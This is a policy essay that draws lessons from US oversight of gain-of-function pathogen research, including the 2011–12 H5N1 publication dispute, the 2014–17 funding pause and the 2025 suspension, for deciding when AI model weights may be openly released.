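# Lessons from gain-of-function oversight for deciding when model weights may be released

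## What was overseen, and why compare it with releasing model weights?

Gain-of-function research is laboratory work that gives an organism a new or enhanced property. Most of it raises no special alarm, but research that makes pathogens more transmissible or more harmful is disputed. Since 2011 the United States government has tried several ways to control this disputed research, from asking journals to hold back papers to refusing to fund a defined class of experiments. AI developers face a related choice when they decide whether to publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take them back.

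Others have made this comparison. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) compared language models with biology because biologists already had long experience of governing research that can be used for good or harm. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) points to access safeguards and publication norms in biosecurity as possible lessons for AI. How much of that experience applies to AI depends on which decision in biology is most like releasing a model.

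### The research and the dispute over it

Researchers alter a pathogen's genes to learn how it infects, spreads and causes disease. Such changes also happen in nature. In 1997 a strain of H5N1 bird flu passed from poultry to people in Hong Kong without an intermediate host, such as a pig, and caused a deadly outbreak. Gain-of-function researchers hope that seeing a dangerous change in the laboratory will let scientists recognize it in the wild.

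Defenders of gain-of-function research expect it to help surveillance. H5N1 now circulates in American dairy cattle, and researchers search samples of the virus for genetic changes that might let it spread more easily among people. Knowing which changes matter could give health officials time to contain an outbreak. Defenders also expect help with vaccines and drugs, since the experiments can show which parts of a virus make good targets and how resistance might arise. Critics fear that a modified pathogen will escape by accident or be stolen, or that someone will use the published results to build a weapon. Some also doubt the benefits, because a mutation found in a laboratory may never appear in nature.

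*High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, collects the evidence on both sides. GAO reviewed scientific literature and biosecurity reports and interviewed eight experts. Seven of the eight agreed that the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of them called the advances incremental. The experts split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. GAO chose them for their range of views, so the split shows that informed people disagree but doesn't measure how common each view is.

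The evidence of harm is also unsettled. Seven of the experts accepted that the research can pose safety and security risks, but none of the literature identified an illness or outbreak that had definitively resulted from it. One expert said it had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt", and another thought a laboratory accident was one of several possible explanations. GAO had noted in earlier work that some laboratory changes look the same as natural ones, which makes such questions hard to settle. Officials have therefore had to write rules without agreement on the research's benefits or harms.

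Those rules repeatedly use two official categories. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and likely to cause serious disease. An enhanced potential pandemic pathogen (ePPP) is a potential pandemic pathogen that results from raising a pathogen's transmissibility or virulence. A virus recovered from nature is not an ePPP, however dangerous it is.

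Dual use research of concern (DURC) is legitimate life-science research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Whether research counts as DURC depends on what the knowledge or product would let other people do, while the ePPP category covers experiments according to the organism they create. A single project can fall under both. DURC is closer than ePPP to the question that a model release raises.

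### Funding, conduct and publication

Overseers can intervene when scientists apply for funding, while they do the work, or when they want to publish. Accidents and theft require a laboratory that holds the organism, so rules on how the work is done address them most directly. Misuse of the results becomes much easier after publication. Refusing to fund an experiment prevents all of these harms, provided that nobody else pays for it.

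Refusing a project at the funding stage wastes the least effort, but the reviewer has only a proposal and must predict what the experiment will produce. HHS set up a review of this kind in 2017. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes how funding agencies referred proposals that they "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use ePPPs, and a departmental group assessed them before any award. One of the group's eight criteria was that the researchers would communicate their results responsibly, so it had to consider publication before there were any results.

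Rules on conduct can apply more widely than grant conditions. The Federal Select Agent Program, for example, regulates the possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins. Laboratories that hold them must generally register, prepare safety and security plans, and admit inspectors.

Publication comes last, so editors can judge the actual findings instead of guessing from a proposal. But by then the organism may already exist, and the authors and their colleagues already know how they made it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites World Health Organization guidance that spreads responsibility for such risks among scientists, institutions, funders, publishers and governments throughout a project.

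The American rules are strictest about funding. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which is defined by seven listed outcomes and the potential for serious harm to society. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must also check work that other sponsors pay for, while the policy only strongly encourages institutions that receive none to check theirs. Journals "should consider establishing review procedures" for manuscripts that describe potential DGOF research, but the policy does not require them to.

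The main steps since 2011 were these:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2011–12 | Government advisers and journals dispute whether to publish two papers on H5N1 influenza in full; the first federal DURC policy follows. |
| 2014 | The government extends DURC duties to research institutions and, on October 17, pauses funding for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. |
| 2017 | HHS adopts case-by-case review of proposed ePPP research, and the pause ends. |
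| 2024 | The White House issues a single policy for DURC and enhanced pathogens. |
| 2025 | An executive order calls for a replacement policy and a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work. |
| 2026 | The July policy bars federal funding for DGOF research and replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. |

The 2026 policy does not restrict most AI work. It prohibits purely computational research, including the development of models and software, only if an entity on a government list of concern takes part. If a computational design leads to a proposal to make a dangerous organism, the policy applies to that proposal.

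### Model weights and open release

An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the model performs as its developers want. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, studied what happens when a developer publishes the weights. Other people can customize the model for far less than it costs to train one. They can run it on their own or rented machines without sending data to the developer, who can no longer see what they do with the model or stop them.

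An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. It is not necessarily open source, which usually implies published code and few limits on use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of access between full secrecy and full openness. A company may let people use a model only through an application, let outside programs send it requests, or let customers adjust it while the weights stay on the company's computers. In each case, the company can still change the model or end someone's access.

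Open release has substantial benefits. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but people who could never afford that can adapt an open one to a minority language or to medical note-taking. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines and keep patient records there. Independent researchers can look for flaws that the developer missed. But a malicious user can also strip out the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. Licenses offer little protection against misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users had adopted models from the American company Meta although its license forbade that use.

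Nobody can reverse a release of model weights. A hosting site can delete its copy, which will stop many casual users, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep them and share them again. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. The operator of a closed model can also correct a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest because the risks cross borders along with the weights.

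The case for precaution with open-weight models, as with pathogen research, took shape before the gravest harm people feared had been recorded. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet occurred, and warned against treating its absence as proof of safety.

### Which decision a release resembles

Deciding to pay for a training run is the nearest counterpart to deciding to fund an experiment. The funder has to forecast what the model will be able to do before it exists. But while a virologist often applies for money to a public agency, which can refuse or attach conditions, an AI company usually spends its own or its investors' money and doesn't need a grant to be approved.

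Training a model and using it inside the company resemble laboratory work. The hazardous thing now exists, but its makers still hold it, and much of the danger is that it could get out. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, but they cited research indicating that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Containment is only part of the problem, because a model can do consequential work without leaving the company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore seeks ways to alert outside authorities to internal uses that cross regulatory thresholds.

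Releasing model weights is most like publishing a paper. Weights, like a paper's text, are information that people can copy at almost no cost, and a single release serves both honest and malicious users. Both decisions come after the work is complete and cannot be reversed. Whether the similarity extends to legal protection is disputed. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that some commenters argue the First Amendment protects sharing weights, as some courts have held for open-source software. It also cites an essay in which the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that no such general right exists.

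Releasing weights is more serious than publishing a paper, which limits the parallel between them. A paper describes how scientists did something, and a reader who wants to repeat it needs a laboratory, materials and skill. Weights are the working product. Someone who downloads them needs enough computing power to run them, which for the largest models may mean renting machines in a data center, but does not have to rebuild the model from a description. A closer biological equivalent would be publishing the paper and mailing out samples of the organism with it.

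A paper also needs an editor's approval before a journal will print it, while a developer can post weights without asking anyone. However, reviewers can test a finished model, which they cannot do with a grant proposal.

The comparison is imperfect because the American government has used its strongest powers over pathogen research at the funding stage, which has the weakest counterpart in commercial AI. The most important decision for open weights, whether to release them, corresponds to publication, where the government has relied mainly on advice and persuasion.

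### A yardstick for both fields

GAO developed a general test for overseers in fields where accidents are unlikely but could have severe and far-reaching effects. It has applied the test to nuclear safety, oil and gas management, and high-containment laboratories, and in 2023 used it to judge the HHS review of ePPP research. Each of the test's five elements has a plausible equivalent for pre-release review, in which someone other than the developer assesses a model before its weights are released.

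| Element | What GAO looks for | Equivalent in a review of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to perform reviews | The overseer can carry out reviews and knows enough to check compliance. | The models that need review reach the reviewer, with enough access to examine them. |
| Transparency | The people most affected can obtain key information. | Developers and the public can learn who reviews models and how the criteria work. |
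| Technical expertise | The overseer has enough staff to make sound safety and security assessments. | Reviewers understand both the models and the fields in which misuse would do harm. |
| Independence | The overseer is structurally separate from those it oversees. | Reviewers do not answer to the developer. |
| Enforcement authority | The overseer has clear and sufficient power to require compliance. | Reviewers can delay or stop a release. |

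These elements describe the quality of an overseer, but they don't settle how much risk it should accept or whom its rules should cover. An independent, expert and open body could still forbid useful work or approve something harmful. It could also miss laboratories and companies that aren't required to apply for review. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) observes that many earlier American frameworks bound only government grantees and left much of the private sector to voluntary commitments.

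Irreversibility also means that rules for open weights have to be enforced before publication. A funding agency that discovers a breach can cut off the money and halt the remaining experiments. If a regulator finds out after release that a model is dangerous, it can fine the developer, which may deter the next developer, but the copies stay in circulation.

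## What happened when reviewers tried to hold back finished papers?

In 2011 two research teams completed experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. Virologists study flu in ferrets because the infection resembles human flu in some respects, so the results suggested that H5N1 could cause a pandemic. The virus rarely infected people, but about 60 percent of those with known infections had died.

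Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The US government asked both journals to leave out key details, but dropped the request four months later. This episode is the closest precedent in biology for a reviewer trying to stop the release of a finished AI model.

### The advice and its reversal

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, had paid for both projects. *Science* referred Fouchier's manuscript to NIH, which consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the government on research that could be misused. The board had faced a similar question in 2005, when its members supported publishing two papers on the 1918 flu virus, which killed around 50 million people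 (Enemark, 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations*).

This time the board voted unanimously against full publication. NIH announced on December 20, 2011 that the board had advised publishing the papers' general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Board members defended their vote in *Science* the next month, in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences. They feared that the details would help a person, organization or government develop similar viruses, and judged that this danger outweighed the benefits of publication. HHS passed the advice to the authors and editors as a non-binding recommendation, and both journals held the papers back. Flu researchers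 meanwhile agreed to a voluntary moratorium on such experiments.

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) gathered 22 people, including representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security and preferred full disclosure on public health grounds. The authors presented unpublished data at the meeting and then revised their manuscripts, and HHS asked NSABB to review them again.

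The board met on March 29 and 30 and unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's revised paper after some further scientific clarifications.

The members disagreed about what Fouchier's paper would let a reader do. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so the paper offered no immediate help to an attacker. The minority thought the altered virus appeared to be as pathogenic as its parent strain, and that the paper could enable misuse in the near term. Kawaoka's paper worried them less because his team had used less virulent strains.

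They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority cited new evidence from the field that knowledge of specific mutations might improve surveillance, and thought this knowledge might also guide the choice of vaccine strains. They worried that withholding the results would damage cooperation with other countries. The minority replied that mutations found in the laboratory might not be the ones that arise in nature, and that looking for them could distract from more important ones. They also thought existing surveillance was too weak to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread.

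Outsiders had little way to judge who was right, because the board had drawn on unpublished epidemiological data and HHS had arranged a classified briefing. *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, noted that the board's announcement did not elaborate on the new surveillance evidence. The reversal also does not prove that the December advice was wrong, since the board was now judging revised papers with more information.

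HHS accepted the new advice on April 20. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper that spring, and *Science* published Fouchier's on June 22.

### Why partial publication failed

The December plan called for sending the missing details privately to surveillance laboratories and vaccine researchers, and NIH announced that the government was working on a secure way to do so. Officials had to decide which recipients qualified, who would select them, and how recipients in many countries would keep the material confidential. Fouchier estimated that he could have shared his findings with more than 100 organizations and probably 1,000 experts.

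The WHO group concluded that nobody could solve these problems quickly enough and that redaction was "not viable" for the two papers. The channel still did not exist in late March, when NSABB urged the government to build it before the next dangerous result appeared.

The journals had a strong reason to print gain-of-function papers in full, because they had no other way to get the details to the scientists and health officials who needed them. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, gave this as the reason for his journal's default position of full publication. Enemark cites a survey of 127 journal editors in 27 countries, from which Daniel Patrone and colleagues predicted that editors would resist withholding such research unless a practical system existed for sharing it.

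The information had also begun to spread. Fouchier had spoken in Malta, and editors, board members and officials had handled copies of the manuscripts. Because both teams had used familiar techniques, some participants at the WHO meeting thought knowledgeable scientists could work out what the editors had removed. Enemark answers that a published paper still brings scattered information together and explains it clearly, so readers need less time and skill. Redaction might therefore still have slowed novices.

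American officials had little power to stop publication. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that NSABB had no legal authority to control it. The work was unclassified, and American law did not then restrict scientists from publishing on the internet themselves, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

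Existing law made selective sharing harder. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* explains that American export controls apply to research information that scientists do not publish openly. Sharing the missing H5N1 details with foreign health officials, even in conversation, would have required a license. The virus was circulating abroad, so many of the people with the best claim to the details were foreigners. Secrecy also threatened a 2011 international agreement under which countries provide flu samples in return for a share of the benefits from research on them.

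### The Dutch export license

The Dutch government used trade law to claim a power that American officials lacked. A European Union regulation required a license to export certain goods and technology with both civil and military uses from the EU. The controlled list included highly pathogenic H5 bird flu viruses, and "technology" covered information needed to produce a listed item. *Science* is an American journal, so the government treated sending it the manuscript as an export. According to Enemark, this was the first time anyone in Europe had needed an export permit to submit a manuscript to an international journal. The maximum penalty for sending it without one was six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

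Fouchier at first insisted that he did not need a license. On April 23, 2012, the government held a meeting of thirty experts in The Hague to discuss the risks and benefits of publication. Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), a series of government letters to the lower house of the Dutch parliament, lists both Fouchier and Kawaoka among those present. Fouchier then applied under protest, according to *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015) by the political scientist Koos van der Bruggen, and the government granted the license on April 27. Erasmus Medical Center continued to contest the requirement, and the dispute went to court.

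The regulation exempted "basic scientific research" and information already in the public domain. Fouchier's lawyer invoked both exemptions, arguing that the methods were well known and that the team had only wanted to understand how the virus spreads. On September 20, 2013, the District Court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It held that the team had gone beyond known methods by identifying the genetic changes involved, and it took *Science*'s willingness to publish the paper as a sign that the findings were new. The judges considered an airborne H5N1 virus a practical goal, so they did not count the work as basic research. They added that researchers could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research, because this would weaken states' duty to prevent the spread of biological weapons.

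In mid-2015 the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam annulled that judgment on procedural grounds. It held that Erasmus had suffered no damage, because it had applied for a license and received it, so the District Court should not have taken up the case. The appeal judges did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government could demand a license for a scientific paper.

Scientists faced a threat of prison but had no clear rule to follow. Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that most people still assumed a license was necessary. A researcher who wanted to challenge the requirement would have to sue, either before applying or after a refusal, while the paper remained unpublished. He added that publishing in a Dutch journal would not formally need a license, although readers abroad might see the paper within minutes. Applying export law to model weights posted online would raise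 the same inconsistency.

Enemark objects to the regulation mainly because it let the government choose only between full publication and censorship. He proposes a third kind of license, which would let authors send the complete paper to a list of named recipients after peer review. Recipients could still pass it on, and the paper would probably help the authors' careers less than an article in *Science*, but far fewer people would see the details.

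### Why review at the end leaves few options

NIH had already approved the funding for Fouchier's project, the laboratory had upgraded its containment, and van der Bruggen knew of no rule that Fouchier had broken. But nobody had agreed on a plan for handling the results if the experiment worked. In a September 2012 letter in the Tweede Kamer series, Dutch ministers acknowledged that they had no policy for dual-use research at the application, conduct or publication stage.

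The options narrowed as the work went on. Before the experiment, a funder could have refused to pay for it, changed its design or agreed in advance on who would receive the results. Once the experiment succeeded, blocking a paper could not remove the danger of an accident or theft. After the Malta announcement, other scientists knew that such a virus was possible.

By the time NSABB saw the manuscripts, it could affect only who learned the details and when. Redaction required a system for distributing the withheld details, which would have taken longer to build than publication could reasonably be delayed. The board had no legal power to suppress the papers completely, and doing so would also have denied the results to health officials. Full publication was the only option that anyone could carry out promptly, so even a reviewer who thought the risk was substantial had reason to accept it.

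NSABB also advised identifying and managing dual use concerns early in the research, well before a manuscript was ready. The first federal policy on dual use research of concern, released on March 29 as the board met, adopted that principle by requiring regular review of federally funded projects.

An early review can still miss things. Van der Bruggen reports that Fouchier's team was surprised by its own success, and he recommends assessing a project at the funding stage and again as results come in. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent advisory board to help scientists with these assessments. The Dutch government declined in October 2014, saying that two of its own offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that neither office was independent.

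Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suggest that assessing risks at the start of AI research might threaten openness less than restricting what researchers release. They acknowledge that these risks are hard to foresee because much AI research produces general capabilities with many possible uses.

A reviewer of a finished model has one advantage over NSABB. A scientist must read a paper's details to use them, but a developer can let vetted users work with a model while keeping the weights on its own computers. This arrangement, called managed access, resembles the private channel that officials failed to build in 2012. It helps only if the developer has the service running and has decided who may use it by the time the reviewer objects. Otherwise the reviewer still has to choose between releasing everything and releasing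 nothing.

### Did publication do any harm?

Defenders of full publication can point out that nobody has publicly traced an attack or outbreak to either paper, which is consistent with GAO's finding for the whole field. Fouchier had predicted that terrorists would not use the work, and *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes his argument that they had much easier methods available. Enemark also cites research by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who found that using weapons knowledge depends heavily on organization and management, which do not transfer easily between groups. That finding is less reassuring for model weights because they are already a working product.

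However, the absence of a known attack is weak evidence that the six dissenters were wrong. They feared a catastrophe but did not predict one within a few years. If the yearly chance of misuse were small, a long period without an attack would be likely even if they were right about the danger. Its absence is also no evidence about the risk of publishing the original manuscripts, because the journals published revised ones.

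The case for a surveillance benefit is stronger, though it supports sharing the mutations more clearly than it supports publishing everything. Researchers now look for such mutations in virus samples from American cattle. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* argues that scientists cannot understand pandemic risk by studying existing strains alone, because pandemics arise when viruses evolve. The redacted papers would have omitted the specific mutations, so surveillance laboratories would have lost useful information unless they received it through a private channel.

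To show that open publication itself helped, its defenders would need to name a laboratory that used the details to detect or contain a dangerous strain and would not have been on any restricted distribution list. The NSABB majority had no such example in 2012. They wrote that the data "may benefit public health" and that scientists still needed to validate the idea.

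## What did the pauses in research funding achieve?

NSABB saw the H5N1 papers only after the experiments were over. American officials had more power over experiments not yet funded, and in 2014 they stopped funding some experiments while they worked out new rules. Flu researchers had already declared their own pause in 2012, and President Donald Trump ordered a third in May 2025.

| | 2012–13 | 2014–17 | From May 2025 |
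|---|---|---|---|
| Who called it | Flu researchers | The White House and HHS | The president, by executive order |
| Scope | Certain experiments on H5N1 | New federal money for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible | Federally funded work on any pathogen that met the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research |
| Length | About a year | 38 months; officials had planned for less than 12 | Still in force in July 2026; the order had allowed 120 days for a new policy |
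| Exit condition | The researchers' own decision | A new federal policy | A new policy, then agency guidance and a review body |
| Result | Biosafety guidelines and a funding framework for bird flu | A risk assessment, NSABB's recommendations and the HHS review process | About 40 NIH projects suspended at first; the July 2026 policy |

### The researchers' own moratorium

The first pause lasted about a year, according to Akst in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. During that time, NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued new biosafety guidelines for dangerous bird flu strains, and HHS wrote a framework for deciding whether to fund experiments that might let H5N1 spread through the air between mammals.

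Nobody could have punished a laboratory that continued the research during the moratorium. The new rules also covered only bird flu, leaving open how to handle other viruses that might cause a pandemic.

### The 2014 funding pause

Accidents in federal laboratories revived the dispute. In June 2014, CDC staff sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they mistakenly thought they had killed, and may have exposed many workers. The next month, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room, as GAO recounts. Neither incident involved gain-of-function research, but the government said that such lapses had made it reconsider the risks of funding that research.

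On October 17, 2014, the U.S. government halted new funding for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the respiratory route (U.S. Government, 2014). SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy.

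Officials had less control over work already under way. They stopped projects that the government paid for by contract, but asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily, according to a Q&A that the U.S. Government (2014) published in November. They asked privately funded laboratories to do the same. NIH initially identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause and asked the researchers to judge whether their experiments did. A White House official knew of no other federally funded projects that might qualify.

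Agencies then had to interpret the wording. A CDC board decided that the agency's own projects on vaccines and antiviral resistance fell outside the pause. The Department of Agriculture reached the same conclusion about its bird flu research, which used poultry, because the pause concerned mammals. NIH officials reviewed projects one at a time and consulted the results of earlier studies.

By late November NIH had granted some exemptions. Those that an NIH official described to NSABB (2014) covered animal models of MERS and SARS, which scientists needed to develop treatments and vaccines. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reports that officials loosened the pause for a few studies around the end of 2014, including some on influenza. Officials had evidently defined the paused research so broadly that it included work they wanted to continue.

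### What the risk assessment found

NIH paid Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Maryland, $1.1 million to compare the risks and benefits of the disputed research. Gryphon produced a 1,001-page report in eight months.

Its analysts had little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes or become infected. They therefore asked how much riskier an accident would be with a modified virus than with the unmodified, or wild-type, virus. A worker is equally likely to spill either one, so the comparison does not require knowing how often spills happen. Gryphon calculated risk by multiplying three quantities:

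*Risk = chance of an infection outside containment × chance that the outbreak escapes local control × consequences of a global outbreak*

The analysts estimated the risk from accidents by tracing how combinations of equipment failures and human errors could infect someone. They then used mathematical models of transmission to estimate how far an outbreak would spread.

Only some changes to a virus raised the risk much. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), which summarized Gryphon's results for NSABB, reported that a modified flu virus would pose a greater pandemic risk than any known natural strain if it spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 percent of its victims. Every other combination of traits that Gryphon studied carried less total risk than the 1918 flu virus.

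Gryphon also considered theft and sabotage. Laboratories monitor their workers and can isolate them after an accident, but a thief might infect members of the public without anyone noticing. One such act every 50 to 200 years would create as much risk as laboratory accidents, so Gryphon advised giving security as much attention as safety.

The analysts counted information as a remaining risk only if it could help an attacker and nobody had published it yet. By that rule, little risk remained for influenza, because earlier papers had already described the relevant methods. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, objected that new information, or a new combination of old information, could still help someone do harm. People who debate open-weight models disagree similarly about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models, tools and literature already make possible.

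Gryphon found that some of the research had benefits no other work could provide. Manufacturers needed flu viruses that grow well to produce enough vaccine, and regulators would not approve new antiviral drugs until developers had studied resistance. The case for making animal flu viruses more transmissible was weaker. Such experiments could help identify which natural strains threatened people, especially when a strain had just emerged, but other kinds of data contributed more.

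### How much could anyone trust the numbers?

Gryphon also tried to estimate how often research might start a pandemic. It knew of no laboratory-acquired infections over 20 years in about 100 laboratories, most of which worked on seasonal flu. It calculated that if three infections had gone unreported, work in all 100 laboratories might trigger a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific’s Report*, argued that long intervals like this can make research look safer than it is. He used Gryphon's figures to estimate the risk from a laboratory working on an airborne bird flu virus:

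- Three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years is a rate of 0.0015 per laboratory per year.
- A laboratory with the precautions used for SARS would have about 3 percent of that rate.
- About 0.4 percent of infections would lead to a pandemic, so each laboratory would have roughly a 1 in 5.6 million chance of starting one in a given year.
- If the virus infected a quarter of the world's population and killed 5 percent of those infected, about 90 million people would die.

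Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives an average of 16.4 deaths per laboratory per year. Klotz said no board reviewing research on human subjects would approve a project with that expected death toll, and he called for a ban on making such viruses.

Klotz's answer depends heavily on the guess that there had been three infections. Gryphon considered anywhere from zero to ten, which would put his figure between zero and about 55 deaths a year. Nobody knew the death rate of an airborne strain in people either. Rocco Casagrande, who led the Gryphon study, told NSABB in January 2016 that the absolute estimates were the study's weakest part and should not be the basis for policy. He thought officials should decide how much risk they would accept.

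People on both sides criticized the rest of the study at the same meeting, according to the minutes (NSABB, 2016). Tom Inglesby, who worked on health security at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, rejected the 1918 virus as a threshold for acceptable risk. He also thought the benefits section mainly reflected the opinions of people who favored the research. Gryphon's staff said they had tried to interview scientists who used only alternative methods, but few had replied. Fouchier complained that the study did not account for the extra precautions in laboratories like his, and the NIH virologist Kanta Subbarao said it understated the danger of not doing the research.

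Inglesby's point about the 1918 virus is the most important one for anyone using the results. A change that looks small compared with one of the deadliest known flu viruses may look large compared with a milder one. The NSABB Working Group's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) praised the study overall but acknowledged this problem. The group added that Gryphon had not estimated how likely the benefits were, which made it hard to weigh them against the risks.

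### What NSABB recommended

In May 2016 the working group concluded that only "a small subset" of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need additional oversight. It defined this subset as work likely to produce a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent, the same two traits that HHS later used to define potential pandemic pathogens. Experts from several fields would review such proposals before an agency funded them. They would ask, among other things, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question as well.

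The group thought some studies should not go ahead, but it declined to list them because it wanted principles that applied to any pathogen. It also recommended extending oversight to privately funded research, having an outside body examine how the policy worked, and collecting data on laboratory accidents. Gryphon would have had to guess much less if it had had better accident data.

Public debate changed the proposal. Under the January draft, creating a pathogen counted as research of concern only if the pathogen was also likely to resist control measures. Relman said resistance should not matter if an experiment made a pathogen more transmissible, and the May version no longer listed it as a separate condition.

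The White House recommended in January 2017 that departments set up processes to review projects before funding them. HHS adopted its review process that December, which ended the pause, and later used it to approve two of the paused projects.

Much of this did not require a pause. Gryphon worked from published research, computer models and interviews, and NSABB could have held its meetings while experiments continued. The pause did keep the government from funding more of the disputed work, apart from the exempted projects, before it had a way to review such work. The long debate also produced a more useful definition of the disputed work, which focused on the most dangerous results instead of covering nearly every enhancement of three groups of viruses.

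### What the pause cost

The original timetable gave NSABB and the National Academies six months to finish their work and officials another three months to write the policy, but each stage took about 19 months.

Mark Denison, a coronavirus researcher at Vanderbilt University, told NSABB in November 2014 that the pause affected only a few laboratories but affected them significantly. He noted that scientists still lacked an animal model for MERS while the disease was causing outbreaks in the Middle East.

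The wording also deterred researchers whom officials had not meant to stop. NIH had to write again to the researchers it had contacted to explain that the pause did not cover surveillance and routine study of natural viruses. Even so, Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon said at NSABB's May meeting (NSABB, 2016) that many researchers had stopped work because they weren't sure whether the pause applied to them. He suggested naming officials who could tell researchers when their work fell outside the rules.

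The evidence on careers is weaker. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, warned NSABB that good investigators would leave the field if they met too many barriers, but this was a prediction. Subbarao pointed out that Gryphon's study did not examine the consequences of the pause. NSABB therefore had mostly anecdotes about the harm done by stopping the research, although it had a long analysis of the harm the research itself might do.

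Opponents of a precautionary approach emphasized those losses. Gigi Kwik Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist then at the Pittsburgh center, said such an approach paralyzed decisions and gave up future health benefits. Inglesby, by contrast, wanted the risks and benefits assessed without time limits, and would have funded the most worrying research only if a disinterested party could make a highly compelling case for it.

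### The 2025 suspension

In Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), President Trump blamed the Biden administration for allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. The White House said the order would discourage the "subjective interpretation" that researchers had used to evade earlier rules, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025).

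On June 18, NIH's *NOT-OD-25-127* (2025) announced that the agency would suspend domestic projects that met the order's definition and terminate some foreign ones. Grantees had until June 30 to check whether their own work met the definition.

The widely reported figure of about 40 suspended projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, is sound for the first round. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, put the total at more than 40 and counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news article in *Science*, gives a total of 40, with about half on tuberculosis. NIH later paused at least several more projects. Its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

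Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so scientists don't usually consider it a pandemic threat. But the order's definition included research that makes a pathogen resistant to treatment, and NIH flagged twelve of the tuberculosis projects for that reason. Treatment Action Group said that most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to learn how the bacterium survives drugs or evades the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken the bacterium. NIH also stopped some antibody studies that did not use pathogens directly.

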